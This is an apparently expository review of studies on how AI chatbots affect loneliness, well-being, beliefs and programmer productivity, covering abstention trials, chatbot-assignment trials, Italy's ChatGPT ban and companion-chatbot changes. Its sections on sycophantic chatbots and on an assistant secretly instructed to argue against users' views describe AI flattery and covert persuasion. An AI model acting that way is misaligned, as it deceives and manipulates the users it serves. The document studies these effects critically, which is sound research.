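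People can also use AI without meaning to cheat, because it is built into other products. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, and office software offers to draft documents. A tool that blocks whole web addresses can't remove the AI answers without blocking the search engine too. In the Korean study, people who wanted help abstaining got two extensions, one to block AI services and another to hide Google's AI.

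The trial counted people as non-compliant if the extension detected them using an assistant or if they admitted to it. Of those in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey, 81% complied, as did 92% of the control group. The 81% is best read as an upper limit, because the $80 bonus gave people a reason not to admit to use the extension had missed.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the complier effect. If no one in the control group gave up AI for the whole two weeks, the first stage is about 0.81:

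*−0.099 ÷ 0.81 = −0.12 SD*

The true first stage could be larger or smaller than the compliance rate. A single message made someone non-compliant, so the non-compliers may have abstained on nearly every day, in which case dividing by the compliance rate overstates the effect. But if many apparent compliers were using AI elsewhere, complete abstention would have a larger effect than the trial measured. Either correction is modest and matters less than doubts about whether the effect exists at all.

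### Unequal dropout

Of the people assigned to fourteen days, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The team had hoped that the one-day control would keep dropout similar. Dropout most likely differed because the fourteen-day group still had an $80 bonus to earn, while the control group had finished its single day for $5.71 and had only surveys left.

The gap of 12 percentage points is large compared with the 2 points in the 2020 Facebook trial. The direction of the bias depends on who left. If the control participants who stopped answering surveys had busy social lives, those remaining would be lonelier than the original group, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. If the loneliest control participants left instead, the trial would understate the benefit.

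Matching the two response rates, as the Facebook researchers did in their own check, would mean removing about 36 of the 263 people who finished the fourteen-day arm. If loneliness follows a normal distribution and those 36 are the least lonely, average loneliness among the rest rises by about 0.25 SD, which would turn a benefit of 0.10 SD into a harm of 0.15 SD. Real dropout is never that selective, and the calculation ignores the baseline surveys, which narrow the range. It still shows that dropout could easily account for a small effect.

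Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to deal with dropout. Their main model uses every completed survey, including those from people who later left, and a second analysis gives more weight to people who resemble the dropouts. Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and answers, dropping out is unrelated to how lonely they would have been. Nobody can check this with the trial's data. The follow-up has the same weakness, with 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the controls taking part.

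### A small effect in a trial built for larger ones

The team chose its sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, but the effect it found on loneliness was 0.10 SD. Comparing the two groups only at the end would probably have missed an effect that small. The main analysis could detect it because it used repeated measurements of each person, which reduces noise.

Even so, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant, so the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low, as with the small social media trials.

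The choice of analysis also matters for a result this close to the threshold. Zhao and colleagues said in their preregistration, the plan they filed before analysing the data, that they would compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for each person's starting point. They instead used a model that combines all the surveys and adjusts for demographic characteristics. They disclose these changes, along with a third, the addition of complier estimates. The combined model is a reasonable choice because it wastes less data. The team also reports that leaving out the demographic characteristics made little difference, and that a version of the planned analysis, weighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction, though this doesn't establish that those estimates were statistically significant.

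The statistical significance of the loneliness result also depends on not correcting for multiple tests. The preregistration listed loneliness and emotional state as separate predictions, so the team did not adjust either p-value. Many researchers accept this practice when outcomes are chosen in advance rather than picked from dozens after the results are in. If the team had applied its usual adjustment to these two outcomes together, the p-value for loneliness would have risen from 0.028 to just above 0.05.

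The results for social contact are somewhat firmer. The effects on social support and in-person interactions both remain significant after adjustment, and the daily surveys show effects in the same direction. But all of these results are self-reports from the same people, so any bias in how they answered would affect all of them.

### What participants may have guessed

People who agree to give up AI for money and then repeatedly answer questions about loneliness, friends and time spent with others can probably guess what the study is about. Unlike the 2020 Facebook trial, this one had no long political survey to make those questions less noticeable. The one-day control group only partly addresses this problem, because its members had long since returned to ChatGPT while every blocked page still reminded the others of the experiment.

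Participants reported changes in their social lives but not better moods. If they had wanted to please the researchers, or had expected a healthy break from technology, they would presumably have reported both, so general enthusiasm seems a less likely explanation. However, the daily surveys asked people whom they had seen and for how long, which might itself prompt someone with a free evening to call a friend. Both groups answered those questions, but only the people giving up AI had a reason to connect them with going without it.

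The $80 probably didn't fund the extra socializing, because people had to complete the two weeks to earn it. The payment could have improved their mood by the time of the follow-up, however. OpenAI's research grant covered participants' pay, but the company had no part in designing or analysing the study.

### Who gives up AI for $40 a week

Everyone in the trial had accepted the same payment. The Stanford-led surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest who is left out when a trial offers a single amount. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

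The median willingness to accept payment for giving up AI was $11.40. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority would want hundreds of dollars. About 12% refused even $500, and the mean counts no valuation as more than that, so the true mean is higher. The median price for four weeks without Facebook was $100 in the 2018 trial, though that trial made real offers to a different group of people.

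At $40 a week, a month without AI would pay about $173. The survey's results can be turned into an estimate of how many users would refuse that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of users who refuse an offer of *p* dollars is:

*share refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ 11.40)^β)*

At $11.40 the share is one half, whatever the value of *β*, which sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. A *β* of about 0.41 reproduces the published mean. The share refusing $173 is then:

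*1 ÷ (1 + (173 ÷ 11.40)^0.41) ≈ 0.25*

If *β* is instead chosen to match the 12% who refused $500, the share is 19%. So a payment at the trial's rate would exclude roughly a fifth to a quarter of all users.

A trial that pays $40 a week would exclude more of the people it was meant to study. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. The median for regular users was $36.90 higher than for infrequent users, so it must be at least $36.90. At that median, the same curve gives a refusal rate of about a third. People who use AI at work or for technical help such as programming also valued it more, as did paying subscribers, though the difference for subscribers was smaller. The trial would therefore have too few programmers who depend on an assistant for their work.

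These figures are rough because the survey question was hypothetical. People may also want a different weekly rate for two weeks than for a month. The date is not a problem, since Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations fell only slightly between March and July 2026, when the trial took place. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,895 of the people they screened would accept $40 a week, but not how many otherwise eligible users turned it down.

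It is also unclear how the missing users would have changed the result. Two weeks without AI might lead a heavily dependent programmer to start talking to colleagues again, or to work late and cancel plans. Daily use was unrelated to the effect, which is mildly reassuring, but this finding comes only from people who accepted the payment.

Timing, as well as price, affects who takes part, because people can choose a fortnight when giving up AI is convenient. One student in the Korean study said that she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. The American trial ran from May to July, when many students are on holiday. People who sign up when they have little need for AI will find it easier to give up, and may have more time to see friends anyway. Randomization keeps the two groups comparable, but the effect might be different at a busier time of year.

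### Other abstention studies

No other randomized trial of giving up AI assistants appears to have reported results. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study that has finished recruiting. Its participants go through four phases in about two weeks: normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. They also visit a laboratory five times to do thinking tasks while sensors record their brain and heart activity, breathing and pupil size.

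That study will not rely only on self-reports. The block that people can bypass is also useful because it may help separate the times when someone opens a chatbot out of habit from the times when they want it enough to override the block. The study's weakness is how it compares the phases. If everyone goes through them in the same order, people may do better at the later tasks because they have practised, or worse because they are tired of the study, and the researchers would struggle to distinguish either from an effect of AI.

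*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a trial registered by economists in France, assigns half of a planned 10,000 participants to have daily personal conversations with an AI for four weeks. It also asks both groups how much they would need to be paid to go a week without using AI for personal matters. Comparing their answers would show whether a month of such conversations makes people more reluctant to give them up, which a trial limited to established users cannot do.

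## Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

Several teams have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for a few weeks, the opposite of a deactivation experiment. Participants in these trials are often new to the chatbot, or use it more than they otherwise would because a researcher is paying them. Someone who starts talking to Replika because a researcher asked them to has not built a routine around it, and assigning extra use cannot undo the habits people already have. Zhao and colleagues add that such trials will become harder to run as more people use AI.

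In some of these trials, every participant talks to a chatbot, and the researchers vary only what kind. Such a trial can show which chatbot is better for people, but not whether either is better than none. Suppose a month with a warm chatbot lowers well-being by 0.3 points and a month with a formal one lowers it by 0.2 (invented numbers). The warm group would end up 0.1 points below the formal group, as it would if the warm chatbot had raised well-being by 0.1 and the formal one by 0.2.

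### Word games, journals and strangers

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play online word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The 155 who finished the study did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers checked against time-stamped screenshots.

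Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or what people said about their relationships. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD. Loneliness fell by less than a quarter of that in the abstention trial, so this trial could easily have missed an effect that small.

After the first and second weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). The difference was no longer significant after the third week. Wanting company could be healthy if it leads people to call a friend, or it could mean the chatbot left them unsatisfied, and the questions don't distinguish between the two.

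People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. The researchers did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so this is a correlation between two opinions held by the same person. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62% of respondents from the word-game group who had kept playing. This is some evidence that Replika is not especially habit-forming for people who try it because a researcher asked them to, though people who seek it out may respond differently.

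*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial that assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student chosen at random, or writing one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the journal group, the 2% drop in the chatbot group could have been mistaken for a small benefit of the chatbot.

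Sam did improve students' mood in the short term. UBC's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. It also reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and that students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial did not test this, because it did not vary how much support students gave.

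The human partners had other advantages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they met briefly in person before they began texting and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can become a friend or invite someone to a study group. The trial therefore compares Sam with a potential new friend, a demanding standard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, cautions that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

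De Freitas's review includes more favourable results. In a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness at the time, but the relief did not build up from day to day. In a six-week trial, students who used a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than students who did not get it. The comparison group had no daily task, so some of the benefit could have come from setting aside time for well-being each day.

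### Warm, cold and flattering chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the full vector made the chatbot warm and personal, subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal, and smaller amounts produced versions in between. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

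| Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general well-being) | −0.00 SD | 0.913 |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 SD | 0.339 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100 scale) | +6.0 points | below 0.001 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100 scale) | +5.8 points | below 0.001 |

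The first result is much more informative than the null results for Replika because its 95% confidence interval runs only from −0.05 to +0.05 SD. Over a month, then, a chatbot's warmth made almost no difference to emotional health. Warmer versions did make people more attached, although by the twentieth session participants rated them only 4 points more engaging than colder versions, down from 11 points in the first. Chandra and colleagues, whose five-week trial Guingrich and Graziano summarise, also found that people encouraged to talk to a chatbot about their feelings grew more attached to it, but not more dependent on it.

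People who discussed emotional subjects finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British policy debates (−0.06 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The political group ended the month in better emotional health than these people, while the emotional group ended it about the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, but the team had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them.

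*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of sycophantic chatbots, which tend to affirm whatever their users think. The longest trial assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times in three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement could be harmful.

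Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD (adjusted p = 0.022). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group also had a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family instead of the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. However, satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and sycophancy did not significantly change how well understood people felt by other humans, which was one of the trial's main outcomes.

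These results also do not show that chatbot users are less satisfied with their social lives than non-users. The team measured social satisfaction in the middle surveys, and the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last. Talking to the neutral chatbot might itself have raised or lowered satisfaction, so the trial is better evidence for making chatbots less flattering than for avoiding them.

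### Random conditions and chosen minutes

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. About half already used it at least a few times a week. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic they liked). This made nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

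The trial's best-known result is that participants who talked to the chatbot for longer finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. The team did not randomize how long participants talked. They chose for themselves, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, with an overall mean of 5.3. Guingrich and Graziano describe the associations with longer use as small. Fang and colleagues call them correlations in their abstract but word one heading as if daily use had caused the differences.

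Random assignment made the nine groups similar at the outset, but it did not make heavy users similar to light users within each group. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, with the same weakness as the surveys of Character.AI users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start cannot correct for later events, such as a break-up in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more eager to talk to ChatGPT.

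Using the assigned modality as an instrument for time spent would not solve this problem. Participants with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and those with text for 4.4, but modality also changed the conversations in other ways, which violates the exclusion restriction. For example, about 47% of ChatGPT's text messages were empathetic, compared with 29% of its messages in the neutral voice.

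The estimated effects of modality have a related problem. Fang and colleagues report that both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group, but their model holds daily minutes constant, and people chose those minutes after learning which version they had. Six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice but unusually long with text. Holding minutes constant therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who may be lonelier for other reasons. It also excludes any harm that results from people talking for longer when the chatbot has a voice. The same objection applies to the finding that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. The finding that people talk to ChatGPT for longer when it has a voice is sounder, because it needs no such adjustment.

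### Covert and open persuasion

All of these trials concern well-being and relationships. The main field experiment on belief is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Most earlier studies of chatbot persuasion paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot set up to change their minds. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to promote a view during everyday use.

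Researchers built their own AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the assistant was instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else discussed something unrelated.

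| Shift towards the side argued (95% confidence interval) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions on basic income | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

One reason for the difference is that participants seldom encountered the covert argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, the assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

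Exposure does not explain everything, however. Assignment raised the share of people who heard at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points, so the complier effect is:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD*

Even among people who received the argument, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more arguments but did not change their minds more. The arguments were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

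The team measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. In an earlier test on many of the same participants, conversations favourable to social media shifted opinion by 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 SD after three weeks, still more than six times the covert effect.

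The experiment suggests that a company could not easily change many people's views on one issue by adding a discreet instruction to its chatbot. The company might have even fewer chances to do so in ordinary use, because the team paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few people have firm views. Participants who received the covert arguments were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to go on using it, although they used it as much as the others during the trial.

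A company could go further than this restrained instruction, for example by training a model to persuade or slanting its answers on many subjects at once. The small covert effect also may not apply to people who ask a chatbot how to vote, since their conversations may be closer to the open one. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election, although the interval for that estimate also includes zero.

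All three groups used an AI assistant, so the experiment measures the effect of a secret instruction, not the effect of having an assistant. It cannot show whether everyday use makes people better informed, more extreme or more alike in their opinions.

### Adding a chatbot and taking one away

Giving up AI assistants in the abstention trial did not clearly change people's general well-being, and neither did talking to a warmer chatbot in these trials. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between their three kinds of chatbot.

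The results for loneliness look less consistent. People who gave up AI became slightly less lonely and saw other people more often, but people who took up Replika or Sam became no lonelier than people who played word games or kept a journal. Sample size alone may explain this. With about 100 students in each group, the trial of Sam could reliably detect only effects of at least around 0.4 SD, four times the effect on loneliness in the abstention trial.

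The two kinds of trial also changed people's chatbot use in different ways. Zhao and colleagues took every AI assistant away from people who had mostly used them for practical tasks. Guingrich and Graziano added ten minutes of chat, and both of their groups could presumably keep using ChatGPT for recipes or help at work. If practical use is what reduces contact with other people, it would have done so equally in both groups, and there would have been no difference between them. Habit may also matter. The benefit of stopping was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, and three weeks may be too short for someone to lose the habit of asking colleagues for help.

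The alternative to the chatbot may matter most. A word game or a journal entry involves nobody else, but some of the people who gave up ChatGPT turned to relatives and colleagues. Among Li's students, Sam did as well as a journal but worse than a stranger, so the choice of alternative could greatly affect the result. A chatbot could therefore have little direct effect on loneliness and still leave people lonelier when it replaces human contact.

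This account does not explain why people in the sycophancy trial became less satisfied with their social lives without spending less time with others. A chatbot may also change how people experience the company they have. There may also be no discrepancy to explain, because unequal dropout could have produced the fall in loneliness in the abstention trial.

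## Bans, removals and staggered features as natural experiments

Governments and companies sometimes change who can use a chatbot, or what it does, without asking its users. Some of these changes are natural experiments, and they affect people who would never volunteer for a trial. But researchers must rely on whatever records exist, and in the best-known case these were records of computer programming.

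### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored their access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. The ban came suddenly, no user had chosen it, and people in neighbouring countries kept their access.

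Two teams studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action, and many users state where they live, so the teams could compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, finished their first analysis while Italy's ban was still in force. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, measuring output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%.

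About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, giving roughly 1,900 user-days over the two days. At the usual rate, about 46 of these would have included a release, so a 50% fall means about 23 fewer user-days with a release. The same users showed no significant change on three other measures of activity, and users without an organisation showed none on any of the four. One significant result out of eight is weak evidence that output halved. Over the next three business days, even the effect on releases was no longer significant.

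*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with a larger one. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The main outcome was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Across all users, the ban had no significant effect, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 4%.

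After the ban, the likelihood that less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) recorded some output rose by about 2 percentage points from about 23%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot. The ban had no clear effect on the output of experienced users, although they may have resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

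In contrast, Fatooreh Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, concluded that the ban made programmers less productive, especially beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, contributions (new projects, code changes and proposed changes) fell by 6.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10%).

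| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 8,200 | about 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the ban | 2 business days | 4 business days | 4 weeks |
| Outcome | Publishing a release | Any productive action that day | Number of contributions |
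| Main result | −50%, only for users with an organisation | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Newer users | No significant change | +2 percentage points, from 23% | −15.2% |

### Why the results differ

The difference between the two outcomes could explain why releases halved while daily activity did not change. A release comes at the end of a piece of work, so if a few teams postpone theirs by a week, releases fall sharply for a few days even though nobody writes less code.

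The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain. The length of the study period does not seem to account for it, because Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues also analysed the first week of the ban separately, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, and found an overall fall of 8.7%. The choice between counting actions and recording only whether there were any does not seem to matter either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar patterns both ways. The remaining differences include the comparison countries, the statistical matching that Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues used, and the definition of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky's group of beginners covers about half of all accounts, some of them six years old, while the other team's covers only the newest quarter. Neither team has tested which of these differences matters, so it remains unclear whether ChatGPT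 helped beginners or held them back.

The 6.4% figure may also include a decline that began before the ban. Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues give a separate estimate for each week, relative to the last week before the ban. If that week counts as 100, Italian output compared with the other countries averaged 104.2 in the first four weeks of the study, 99.3 in the next four, 95.3 during the ban and 100.8 afterwards. The fall depends on which earlier weeks serve as the baseline:

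*all eight earlier weeks: 95.3 ÷ 101.8 = 0.936, a fall of 6.4%*

*the last four weeks before the ban: 95.3 ÷ 99.3 = 0.960, a fall of 4.0%*

None of the earlier weeks differs significantly from the baseline week, so the decline could be noise. The recovery after the ban also supports the team's interpretation, because a decline with another cause would probably have continued.

Their claim that ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing by 9.6% is less convincing. They measured knowledge sharing by how often people reviewed one another's code, reported problems or joined discussions. This activity did not change significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT. It was higher after access returned than in the weeks before the ban, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Programmers may have been catching up on reviews they had put off.

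### Evading the ban

None of these studies could observe who had been using ChatGPT or who lost access to it. Many people tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate they would have been without the ban. Over the week, about 9% more people used hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers published fewer releases because they were busy regaining access to ChatGPT. If so, the 50% drop measures the disruption caused by the ban rather than the value of the chatbot.

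Fatooreh Bonabi and colleagues ran their first-week analysis because they assumed few people would have had time to start using a VPN. But search interest in VPNs was highest at the very beginning, which suggests this assumption was wrong.

Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code that the ban did not cover. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using languages it did not. Switching could explain the smaller drop in the first group, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the difference from chance.

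Without a first stage, the 6.4% fall could imply very different effects on the people who lost ChatGPT. Suppose 30% of Italian programmers used it and half of them evaded the ban (both numbers are invented). Only 15% would have lost it, and their output would have to fall by about 43% (6.4 ÷ 0.15) to produce the overall fall. If 55% lost it, their output would have to fall by about 12%.

No one appears to have used the ban to study wellbeing. The closest study to one of belief is *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), which reports that the ban made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between the prices at which investors would buy and sell shares. Because these results concern professional judgments about companies, they provide little evidence about how ChatGPT affects its users' political or personal beliefs.

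Even with good surveys, an effect on loneliness would have been hard to find. Suppose the ban made 10% of Italians stop using ChatGPT, which is generous for 2023, and stopping reduced their loneliness by 0.12 SD, the rough complier effect from the abstention trial. Average loneliness in Italy would fall by 0.012 SD. A simple comparison with another country would then need this many people in each:

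*2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.012)² ≈ 109,000*

A survey of only ChatGPT users could be far smaller, but it would have had to start before anyone knew a ban was coming.

### An AI writing tool that reached Australia late

Change.org, the largest online petition site, introduced a tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this delay to estimate the tool's effects by difference-in-differences.

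Change.org tested versions of the tool on some users in the three countries for 26 weeks before the full launch. The team could not identify those users, so they excluded those weeks and used the 65 weeks before testing as the baseline. During the baseline, the style and success of petitions moved in parallel in Australia and the other three countries. The team also built a classifier to recognise the tool's drafts. This gives a rough first stage, in which the tool had written more than half of new petitions where it was available.

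| Outcome | Effect of access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median length (110 words before the tool) | +54 words | +47 to +60 |
| Median reading level (US school grade 8 before) | +1.5 grades | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions (0.24 before) | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share receiving a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Petitions became longer, more complex and more similar to one another, but no more successful. Only about 35% of petitions received a comment, and the results rule out an increase in that share of more than 1.3 percentage points. The share reaching ten signatures did not rise either.

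This is surprising because longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary had done better before the tool existed. Independent raters also scored petitions written with access to the tool nearly 1 SD higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness. If good writing had caused the earlier successes, more petitions should have succeeded once the tool was available. A likelier explanation is that well-written petitions used to come from committed authors, who also sent them to friends and local newspapers, and that the tool now lets less committed authors write well too.

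This fits Corpus and colleagues' suggestion that people feel less ownership of a text they barely wrote and so promote it less. They also suggest that AI drafts lack local knowledge, and petition titles did become less specific. Readers may also distrust writing that sounds like AI. Change.org did not tell them about the tool, but some may have recognised the style. The team could not distinguish between these explanations because it could not see who shared a petition or why a reader ignored it.

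The team also looked at 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second than for the first. The odds fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times and by a non-significant 18% among people who never had it. Corpus and colleagues see the 25% drop as further evidence that the tool did not help, but the three estimates overlap too much to show that gaining access made the second petition less successful.

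The main analysis has a weakness in that Australia is the only comparison country, so anything unusual there could look like an effect of the tool. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks into the comparison, which may have changed what people petitioned about and how many others signed. The team repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India added to the comparison group and got similar results. An Australian event is also unlikely to have made British and American petitions about 50% longer within weeks, though it could more easily have hidden a small change in their success.

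In the same data, parallel trends held for one outcome but not for another. Corpus and colleagues could not use difference-in-differences to test whether the tool brought more people to the site, because the number of people writing petitions had already been changing differently in Australia than elsewhere. They instead forecast participation from its own past and found no clear departure from the forecast. In a wellbeing study, two countries might similarly share trends in loneliness but not in trust in government, so researchers would have to check each outcome separately.

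### Thirty changes to companion chatbots

Companies that run companion chatbots can close them, replace the underlying model or restrict what people may say to them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In eleven, users completely lost a service, character or model. Most of the others limited how much users could talk, restricted the subjects or altered the model behind a companion. Companies made half of the 30 at least partly for safety, legal or regulatory reasons.

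In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. The companions remained available, but De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companions had become different beings, and mourned them. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. Character.AI came under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In October 2025, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime.

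For 19 of the 30 events, the team found a clear starting date and an active Reddit forum. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to these platforms, from the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. They then used software trained on earlier Reddit posts to classify each post and comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness. They also used a word list to measure how positive and how emotionally intense the language of grief was.

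The team analysed the results with an interrupted time-series model, which projects a forum's earlier trend forward and measures how far the actual posts depart from it. In simplified form:

*expected score = baseline + earlier trend × day + background + jump + change in trend × days since the event*

The background term uses three other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for events that affect Reddit as a whole. Suppose 5% of a forum's posts usually express anxiety, with no upward or downward trend. On the day a company removes a feature, the share rises to 8%, and it then falls by 0.2 points a day. The jump is 3 points and the change in trend is −0.2, so ten days later the share is 6%. (These numbers are invented.)

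The model estimates the effects of all 19 events together. If a small forum has few posts and an extreme result, the model pulls its estimate towards those for similar events.

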